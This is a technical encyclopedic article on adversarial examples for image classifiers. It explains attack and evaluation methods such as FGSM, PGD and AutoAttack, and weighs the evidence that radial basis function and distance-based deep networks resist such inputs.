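# Radial basis function networks and other architectures proposed to resist adversarial inputs

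## How adversarial inputs work and how resistance is measured

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known cases, changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice turns a correct label into a wrong one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and some of the changed images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

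Most defences change how an ordinary network learns, but some change the network itself. An early candidate was the radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each unit's output depends on the distance between its input and a learned centre. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that switching to such a model family can make a classifier significantly less vulnerable. Other researchers have since proposed classifiers that model how each class produces its images, capsule networks (which represent an object through its parts and their arrangement), networks modelled on the brain, and networks with a provable limit on how strongly the output can react to the input. Researchers have measured resistance incorrectly often enough that the details of the measurement matter when judging whether any of these resists attack better than an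 ordinary network.

### The formal definition

Write an image as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, with correct label $y$. A classifier $f$ gives each class $c$ a score $f_c(x)$ and picks the class with the highest. A change $\delta$ makes an adversarial input if

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses essentially this definition. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make. It has to be small enough that the true label stays the same, since a classifier is right to answer 8 if the attacker has redrawn a 3 as an 8. The changed image must also remain valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

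The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm (or max norm) is the largest change to any single number in the image. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Suppose an attacker adds (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03) to a grey image of four pixels. This change has $\ell_\infty$ size 0.03 and $\ell_2$ size 0.06. Adding 0.06 to only the first pixel gives the same $\ell_2$ size but doubles the $\ell_\infty$ size to 0.06. So a limit on $\ell_\infty$ size allows a faint change everywhere, while a limit on $\ell_2$ size allows the attacker to concentrate the change in a few pixels.

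Three image collections supply most of the evidence on alternative architectures.

| Dataset | Images | Numbers per image | Usual budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey, 28 × 28 pixels, 10 classes | 784 | $\ell_\infty$: 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 3,072 | $\ell_\infty$: 8/255 (about 0.031); $\ell_2$: 0.5 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs, commonly 224 × 224 pixels, 1,000 classes | 150,528 | $\ell_\infty$: 4/255 (about 0.016) |

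CIFAR-100, a variant of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, uses the same budgets. The MNIST budget is much larger than the others. Goodfellow and colleagues justified a similar one (0.25) by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. But an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so accuracy at such a budget is meaningless.

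Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget. Readers therefore need to know the norm and budget to interpret a robustness figure.

Testing a classifier with random noise is no substitute for testing it with an attack. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel to MNIST digits, the digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel made it get all of them wrong.

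### How an attacker finds the change

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access but can, for example, build adversarial inputs against a substitute network and hope they also fool the real one (a transfer attack), or query the real model many times and observe its scores. These attacks differ greatly in strength. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to be resistant, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. A seven-step attack using the network's own gradients reduced this to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was run on a separately trained copy and then transferred. It was 86.0% when the copy had ordinary training, so a test using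 only that attack would have made the network look almost immune.

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Training a network means computing how its loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the output is, changes with the weights. FGSM computes instead how the loss changes with the input. For a small change,

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x,y),$$

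and if each coordinate of $\delta$ may be at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the last term is largest when every coordinate moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Suppose the gradient at the four-pixel image above is (0.8, −0.1, 0.02, −1.5). Its signs are (+, −, +, −), so at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ FGSM adds the first of the two changes in that example and returns (0.53, 0.17, 0.83, 0.37). The loss barely depends on the third pixel, but FGSM changes it as much as the fourth. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST to raise the error of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks behave too linearly.

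FGSM trusts the gradient at one point for the whole journey. Where the loss surface curves, that is a poor guide, and projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for it with many small steps:

1. Start at $x$, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x^t$, and move each coordinate by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
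3. Project back into the permitted set. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm this means clipping each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, and to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat, and if wanted run the whole procedure again from other random starts.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and always has a positive gradient reaches 0.53 after three steps. The fourth step takes it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker typically steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ whenever it is longer than that.

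### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. The attack is easy to leave out, but the figure is misleading without it. Mądry and colleagues tested one MNIST network at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with increasingly strong attacks. Its accuracy was 98.8% with no attack, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Each attack found adversarial inputs that a weaker one had missed, and none could rule out the existence of more. If an evaluator keeps every success from every attack, a further attack can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

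An attack can fail even when the model is not resistant. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial inputs, even though such inputs exist. Attacks that follow those gradients fail, so the model appears more resistant than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to make such mistakes rarer. It combines four attacks that need no tuning for each model. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls. One of these maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a ratio of differences between logits, the class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. This ratio stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest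 change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Using several different attacks can expose weaknesses that a single attack misses. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, because the model's very large logits had driven its gradients to zero. The logit-ratio attack reduced it to 41.16%. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test and state that it is not the ultimate attack.

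The opposite approach is to prove that no attack can work. A verifier computes bounds on the class scores over all permitted changes to an image, and it certifies the image if these bounds show that the correct class always scores highest. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are certified. The bounds are usually looser than the network's actual range of scores, so an image that fails may still be safe, and certified accuracy is a lower bound on true resistance.

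For one MNIST network at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Croce and Hein's evaluation lists a certified accuracy of 93.32% and a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 93.96%. Of the 10,000 test digits, 9,332 are proven robust, and 604 are either misclassified without an attack or successfully attacked. The other 64 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two percentages. The original paper had reported 96.38% under a weaker attack, which AutoAttack showed to be too high. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack is unusually narrow here, largely because the network was trained for certification. For networks trained without that aim, certified accuracy often falls far below the true figure, and computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out.

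RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted image classifiers at the fixed CIFAR and ImageNet budgets given above. It also lists a lower robust accuracy if any other attack achieves one. Its software flags a model when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beats the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points, which should rarely happen unless the gradients are misleading. A model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% prompted the flag. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.40%.

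The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because no standard attack is reliable on them. As a result, some unusual architectures have no comparable score, such as classifiers that draw random weights for each prediction or search for the best explanation of each image. Researchers have to test each one with an adaptive attack, designed for that particular defence, and the result depends on how good the attack is.

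### Adversarial training, the method to beat

The standard defence needs no new architecture. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial inputs generated against its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut a network's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its usual form, as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

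The inner part is the attack, which looks for the worst permitted change to each image. The outer part is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$ on the altered images. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the results. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, so each update took about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

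The resistance a network gains from adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training and on the network's size. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large budget, the network adapted to the narrow set of inputs that FGSM produces and showed no resistance to PGD. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, though the same networks learned well from unaltered images. A comparison between two architectures can therefore reflect a difference in size rather than in design.

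On MNIST, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean inputs to 6.4% under FGSM, while the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, adversarial training gave 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and lowered clean accuracy to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training. These results have held up unusually well. Croce and Hein's test reduced the CIFAR-10 robust accuracy only to 44.04%, while it reduced that of five newer models from a claimed 57% to 69% to between 27% and 37%.

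Later variants, with more data and larger networks, have produced considerably more robust models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy still suffers, with the CIFAR-10 models at that budget losing an average of 7.59 percentage points against the same architecture, or its nearest relative, with ordinary training. An architecture that resisted attack by its structure might avoid both this loss and the computation needed to run PGD throughout training, which is a large part of its appeal. To count as an improvement, it would have to match an adversarially trained network of similar size, at the same budget, under an attack at least as strong.

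## Why radial basis function networks were expected to resist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they are too linear. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the networks are too non-linear, with rare pockets of misclassified inputs scattered among the correctly classified ones. If Goodfellow and colleagues were right, a network built from strongly non-linear units should resist better, and RBF units were their main example.

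### The linear explanation

A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, the output changes by $w \cdot \delta$. As in FGSM, the worst $\delta$ moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$, here in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives

$$w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

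where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. An MNIST digit has 784 inputs. With an average weight of 0.1 and a budget of 0.1, the output shifts by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84, although each pixel contributes only about 0.01. With the same weights and budget, an ImageNet photograph of 150,528 numbers would allow a shift of about 1,505.

Random noise shifts the output much less than an adversarial change of the same size, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.28, which is 28 times smaller. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that this gap grows with the square root of the number of inputs for every linear classifier.

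Most deep networks consist of nearly linear parts, though the networks as a whole are not linear. The common rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers chose such units because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the same near-linearity lets many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

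### A unit that responds only near its centre

An RBF unit in their paper has the form

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \exp\!\big(-(x-\mu)^\top \beta \,(x-\mu)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the learned centre and the matrix $\beta$ sets how quickly the output falls in each direction. If it falls equally fast in all directions, the output is $\exp(-b r^2)$, where $r$ is the Euclidean distance to the centre. With $b = 0.02$, the output is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of 5, 0.14 at 10 and 0.0003 at 20. A linear unit has no such limit, and its output keeps growing as the input moves along the weights.

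The difference is clearest on inputs that resemble no digit. Goodfellow and colleagues gave several MNIST classifiers 10,000 images of noise and counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35% for a maxout network (a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions), 59.8% for a linear classifier and 0% for an RBF network. The noise images lie far from every digit, where an RBF unit necessarily outputs almost zero. Adversarial inputs are a harder test because they lie close to real digits.

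### The 2014 experiment

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to attack an RBF network with no hidden layers on MNIST. They had attacked a linear classifier and a maxout network in the same way.

| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

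The paper calls RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples" because their confidence is low whenever an attack succeeds. On clean digits, the RBF network's average confidence was 60.6%.

That description conflates being right under attack with being unsure when wrong. The RBF network mislabelled more than half of the attacked digits, whereas the adversarially trained maxout network in the same paper mislabelled 17.9% under FGSM. But the RBF network was far less confident in its mistakes than the adversarially trained network, whose average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Low confidence helps only if someone can act on it, for instance by declining to use the answer.

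The confidence figures are also not directly comparable. The linear classifier's ten class probabilities must sum to 1, so its highest is always at least 10%. The RBF network's average of 1.2% is possible only if it scores each class separately. Separate scoring alone can change the results. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave the maxout network separate outputs for each class, its error on noise images fell from 98.35% to 68%.

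The error rate is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the RBF network's error rate on clean digits, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes the attack caused. FGSM also takes a single step based on a linear approximation, which should work poorly against an RBF network by the paper's own argument. A stronger attack could only have found more errors, and an attacker seeking high-confidence errors could have searched for inputs close to a wrong centre.

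### Why a distance unit still makes mistakes

An attacker who can change each of $n$ pixels by up to $\varepsilon$ can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. For MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, that is 0.25 × √784 = 7, so the image's distance to any centre can rise or fall by up to 7.

Suppose a digit lies at a distance of 5 from the correct centre and 9 from a wrong one, with $b = 0.02$ for both. The outputs are 0.61 and 0.20, and the network answers correctly. If an attack raises the first distance to 10 and leaves the second unchanged, the outputs become 0.14 and 0.20. The network now answers incorrectly with low confidence, as in the 2014 experiment.

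An attacker may be able to change each distance by 7, so bounding the two distances separately guarantees the label only if the wrong centre is more than 14 farther away than the correct one. This is possible only if the centres are more than 14 apart. MNIST images can be at most 28 apart, since each of their 784 pixels lies between 0 and 1. Two purely black-and-white centres would have to differ in more than 196 pixels, a quarter of the image, to be more than 14 apart.

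Measuring distance gives no protection in itself, because a linear unit whose weight vector has length 1 can also shift by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, the same limit of 7 as a unit that measures Euclidean distance. The factor of √784 arises because the budget limits the change to each pixel, while the unit measures Euclidean distance across all of them. A unit that measured distance in the max norm could change by at most 0.25.

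In the simplest RBF network, with one centre per class and equal widths, even the boundary between two classes is linear. The network picks the nearer centre, and the difference between the two squared distances is

$$\|x-\mu_1\|^2 - \|x-\mu_2\|^2 = 2(\mu_2-\mu_1)\cdot x + \|\mu_1\|^2 - \|\mu_2\|^2 .$$

The $\|x\|^2$ terms cancel, leaving a linear function of $x$. The exponential changes the network's confidence but not which class it predicts. A curved boundary requires widths that differ between classes, or several centres per class.

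### How errors transfer between models

The linear explanation was also meant to account for why adversarial inputs transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that different networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a change in the same direction fools them all, often into the same wrong class. An RBF network is far from linear, so it should not follow this pattern.

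"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a test in which adversarial inputs built against a deep maxout network were given to a linear classifier and a shallow RBF network. On inputs that fooled the maxout network, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this difference came from the RBF network making fewer mistakes. Among inputs that both the maxout network and the model compared with it got wrong, the linear classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

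Two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, so the RBF network's errors were far from independent. The network also agreed with the linear classifier 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that its behaviour has a strong linear component. One likely reason is that simple RBF networks have linear boundaries. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) later reported that relatively few adversarial inputs transferred between convolutional networks and deep networks with RBF units in the last layer.

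### Precision, recall and the difficulty of training

Goodfellow and colleagues compared linear and RBF units in terms of precision (how often a unit is right when it responds) and recall (what share of the inputs it should respond to it does respond to). A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, so it has high recall but also responds strongly to unfamiliar inputs. An RBF unit responds only near one point, so it has high precision but misses many genuine examples.

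A unit too narrow to respond to an attacked digit would also fail to respond to the same digit with a stroke shifted slightly. If a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide shifts one pixel to the right, 20 pixels lose their ink and 20 others gain it, so the image moves by a distance of √40, or about 6.3. That is nearly as far as the attacker can move it at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

Hidden layers could in principle learn features that stay the same when a digit shifts. Goodfellow and colleagues tried various models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. When they trained these models with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist attack had a high error on its training data.

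They did not explain the failure, but the shape of the unit may be the reason. Gradient descent adjusts a centre according to how much the output changes when the centre moves. With $b = 0.02$, the slope of the output is about 0.12 at a distance of 5 and about 0.0003 at a distance of 20, so a centre that starts far from the data gets almost no gradient to move it closer. This flatness can also mislead an attack that follows gradients.

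From this they inferred a general trade-off: "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." They hoped that better training methods would eventually make strongly non-linear models practical. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) pursued this idea with networks of highly non-linear units. Adversarial training instead weakened the trade-off while keeping the easily trained units, but it required more computation and lowered accuracy on clean inputs.

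### Whether high dimension is to blame

The argument for RBF networks depends on the linear explanation of adversarial examples being correct. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the formula $\varepsilon m n$ gives how far the attack shifts the output but ignores the size of the output itself. Both grow with the number of pixels, so the ratio between them need not change.

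They tested this on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, once at the usual 28 × 28 pixels and once with the digits enlarged to 200 × 200. The error rate was 2.7% in both cases. To make the classifier mislabel 99% of the test digits, they needed changes with an $\ell_2$ length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over all pixels, each of these changes is about 0.16 per pixel, even though the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

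They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial inputs. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half past grey, at which point a person would also see the class change.

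Both examples count against the claim that linearity and high dimension are enough, but enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding information. The original argument works much better when the weights are unrelated to the input. If each pixel is 0.5 and the weights are 0.1 with random signs, the output typically has a magnitude of about 1.4, while an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can shift it by 7.84.

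Recent theorems on untrained networks concern this second situation. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial inputs exist for several types of convolutional network with random weights. Among all the inputs an attacker could reach by rotating the original, a random network typically gives each label to a substantial share. In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere lies close to any region covering a substantial share of it. The proof shows that a nearby adversarial input exists but gives no method for finding it.

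*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that, in random convolutional networks, a single gradient step flips the label with a probability of at least 95%. The step's length is of the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input and $d$ is its dimension. Ignoring a constant that depends on the network, the step is 3.6% of the input's length when $d$ is 784 and 0.26% when $d$ is 150,528.

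Their proof resembles the linear explanation. It shows that the output is small, the gradient is not, and the gradient barely changes over the distance needed to reverse the output's sign. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, limits on their widths and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Most importantly, it does not cover how training changes the network.

### Whether trained networks are too linear

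In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation on trained networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line crosses from one piece to another, so they could follow the path from an image to its FGSM version.

The path crossed many pieces. On MNIST, an ordinarily trained network had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit length in the FGSM direction as in a random one. The gradient along the path differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

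The number of pieces is weak evidence, because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. The change in the gradient is stronger evidence, because it means the linear approximation behind FGSM is poor. But FGSM can succeed even with a poor approximation, as long as taking the full step in its chosen direction raises the loss enough.

Networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur trained to withstand attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than ordinary networks, so they were more linear. This is a greater problem than the first finding for the idea that non-linearity brings resistance. The formula $\varepsilon m n$ is consistent with this result, because the output of a linear function with small weights changes little when the input changes slightly. Resistance depends more on how steeply the output changes near an image than on whether the change is linear.

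### Other explanations and what they imply for RBF units

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different cause, which they called boundary tilting. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a boundary tilts towards a direction in which the data barely vary, it can pass very close to every image and still separate the classes almost as well. In one of their calculations, where the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels.

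On this account, the least vulnerable flat boundary lies halfway between the two classes' average images. A two-class RBF network with equal widths and its centres at those averages has this boundary. It could resist adversarial inputs better than an ordinary linear classifier, though for a reason unrelated to non-linearity. It would usually be less accurate, because the flat boundary with the fewest errors generally lies at a different angle.

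Fawzi and colleagues blamed classifiers' vulnerability on their lack of flexibility. Their example uses 2 × 2 images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, with one class slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's direction and relies on brightness, so a change of length 0.1 reverses its output. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies neighbouring pixels together, detects the direction and withstands changes up to a length of 0.71. Neither classifier makes errors on the unaltered images.

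They then trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST. With an RBF kernel, such a machine is a weighted sum of RBF units centred on training images. After scaling every image to length 1, they estimated the smallest $\ell_2$ change to each image that alters the classifier's answer.

| Classifier | Test error | Average smallest change |
|---|---|---|
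| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| RBF kernel, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| RBF kernel, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 |

This result is better evidence for RBF units than the 2014 experiment because it concerns the predicted label rather than the confidence. The narrow RBF classifier was the most accurate of the five, and changing its label took a change to the image four times as large as for the linear classifier. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, so a boundary midway between them would be about 0.36 away, and the narrow RBF classifier's boundary was close to that distance.

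The wide RBF classifier, however, did worse than the quadratic and cubic ones. This supports flexibility as the cause more than any special property of RBF units. The task was also easy, with two classes. The search could miss smaller changes, so the figures in the last column may be too high.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attributed adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and the interference is small. But an attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with one target feature, and their effects add up, much as the effects of small pixel changes do in the linear explanation.

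In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the network more vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training reduced superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier of realistic size, but they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not test whether it made the network more vulnerable. They describe superposition as at least one cause of adversarial vulnerability and note that no explanation is widely accepted.

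If they are right, the position of the RBF units in a network matters. A network that computes features with ordinary layers and then measures their distance to a centre would still have overlapping features. An attacker could use the overlap to move an image's features towards the wrong centre, making the RBF unit respond with high confidence.

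## Deep networks that classify by distance to a learned centre

In a deep RBF network, ordinary layers turn an image $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$, and the last layer measures how far these features lie from a learned centre for each class. The network assigns the image to the class with the nearest centre.

### From LeNet-5 to a distance that trains easily

The design is older than the study of adversarial inputs. LeNet-5, a character-recognition network from 1998, computed

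$$\hat d_k(x) = \|f(x) - W_k\|_2^2$$

for each character $k$ and chose the smallest. In one version, its designers fixed each centre $W_k$ in advance as a small picture of the character, coded in +1s and −1s. In another, training also adjusted the centres. That version needed a loss that pushed images away from the wrong centres. If the loss rewarded only closeness to the right centre, the network could reduce it to zero by mapping every image and every centre to the same point. Later networks dropped the distance layer for a linear layer followed by softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities and is easier to train.

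In *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra brought the distance layer back in a more general form:

$$d_k(x) = \|A_k^\top f(x) + b_k\|_p^p .$$

The matrix $A_k$ sets how much each direction in feature space counts for class $k$. If $A_k$ is the identity matrix, $b_k$ is minus the centre and $p = 2$, this is LeNet-5's distance. With $p = 1$, it is a sum of absolute differences. They trained the network with a loss borrowed from metric learning, the study of how to learn useful distances:

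$$J_{\text{ML}} = \sum_i \Big( d_{y_i}(x_i) + \sum_{j \neq y_i} \max\big(0,\, \lambda - d_j(x_i)\big) \Big).$$

The first term pulls each image towards the correct centre, and the second pushes it away from every wrong centre closer than $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and an image lies at a distance of 2 from the correct centre and 4 and 15 from two wrong ones. The loss is 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. Training will reduce the 2 and increase the 4, but the 15 has no effect because it is greater than $\lambda$. A second version, SoftML, replaces the maximum with the smooth function $\log(1 + \exp(\lambda - d_j))$.

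This loss uses the distance itself instead of its exponential, so even a distant centre receives a gradient. Near-zero gradients probably hampered earlier attempts. On MNIST, a small convolutional network with ten features and a distance layer reached 99.23% accuracy, compared with 99.06% for the same network with softmax.

To resist attack, the network also needs a threshold $T$. It gives no label to an image whose nearest centre is farther away than $T$. Zadeh and colleagues expected this to make each class's region of feature space small and finite, so that unfamiliar inputs would fall outside every class's region.

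Their most accurate network does not have that property. It uses the matrices $A_k$ to reduce the ten features to two numbers before measuring the distance. The distance is therefore zero throughout a flat, eight-dimensional subset of feature space, so features can move arbitrarily far from the training data within that subset and still count as lying exactly at the centre.

### The MNIST test

Zadeh and colleagues attacked the first 100 MNIST test images using Foolbox, a library of standard attacks, with its default settings. For each image, they tried to make the network output each of the nine wrong digits. They set the threshold so that the distance networks kept 98% or 95% accuracy on unaltered images. They trained some of the networks with random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel.

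The table gives how many of the nine wrong digits each attack could produce from an image, on average. The iterative attack repeats FGSM in small steps, and the gradient attack moves along the gradient itself instead of its sign.

| Network | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary, trained with noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| SoftML, 98% | 0.97 | 4.86 | 0.73 |
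| ML, 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| ML, 98%, trained with noise | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| ML, 95%, trained with noise | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The distance networks trained with noise did better than the ordinary ones under every attack. But when the networks were trained without noise, the iterative attack fooled the SoftML network on almost five times as many targets as the ordinary network. The changes it made were larger for the SoftML network, with an average $\ell_2$ length of about 4.7 compared with 1.4 for the ordinary network. Because the attacks had no common budget, it is unclear how many of the successes on either network would count at a fixed $\varepsilon$.

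The results for the ordinary network suggest that the attacks were weak. Although that network had no defence, the iterative attack reached only about one of the nine wrong digits. Tests with these attacks therefore can't establish much about a defended network.

Zadeh and colleagues also used L-BFGS, the slower attack that Szegedy and colleagues had used to find the first adversarial examples. The attack needed an average change of length 1.4 for the ordinary network and 2.0 for the ML network at 98%. With noise in training, these averages rose to 2.1 and 3.2. The distance layer and the noise each increased the required change by about half, so an ordinary network trained with noise was roughly as resistant as a distance network trained without it. In their pictures, the altered images for the distance network often resemble the target digit, as one would hope with a resistant classifier.

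But L-BFGS also missed smaller changes. The 98% and 95% versions are the same network with different thresholds, so any adversarial input that the stricter 95% version accepts also fools the 98% version. The smallest successful change at 95% therefore cannot be smaller than the one at 98%. Yet L-BFGS found smaller changes at 95% in all four comparisons, for example 1.8 instead of 2.0 for the ML network without noise. Unless the averages cover different images, the true figures at 98% are lower than those in the paper.

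Another problem was that the attacks that aimed for any wrong label often produced images the network refused to label, which Zadeh and colleagues counted as failed attacks. An attacker who knew about the threshold would instead keep reducing the distance to a wrong centre until it fell below $T$. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, calls an evaluation without such adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

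### Why equal widths give a linear boundary

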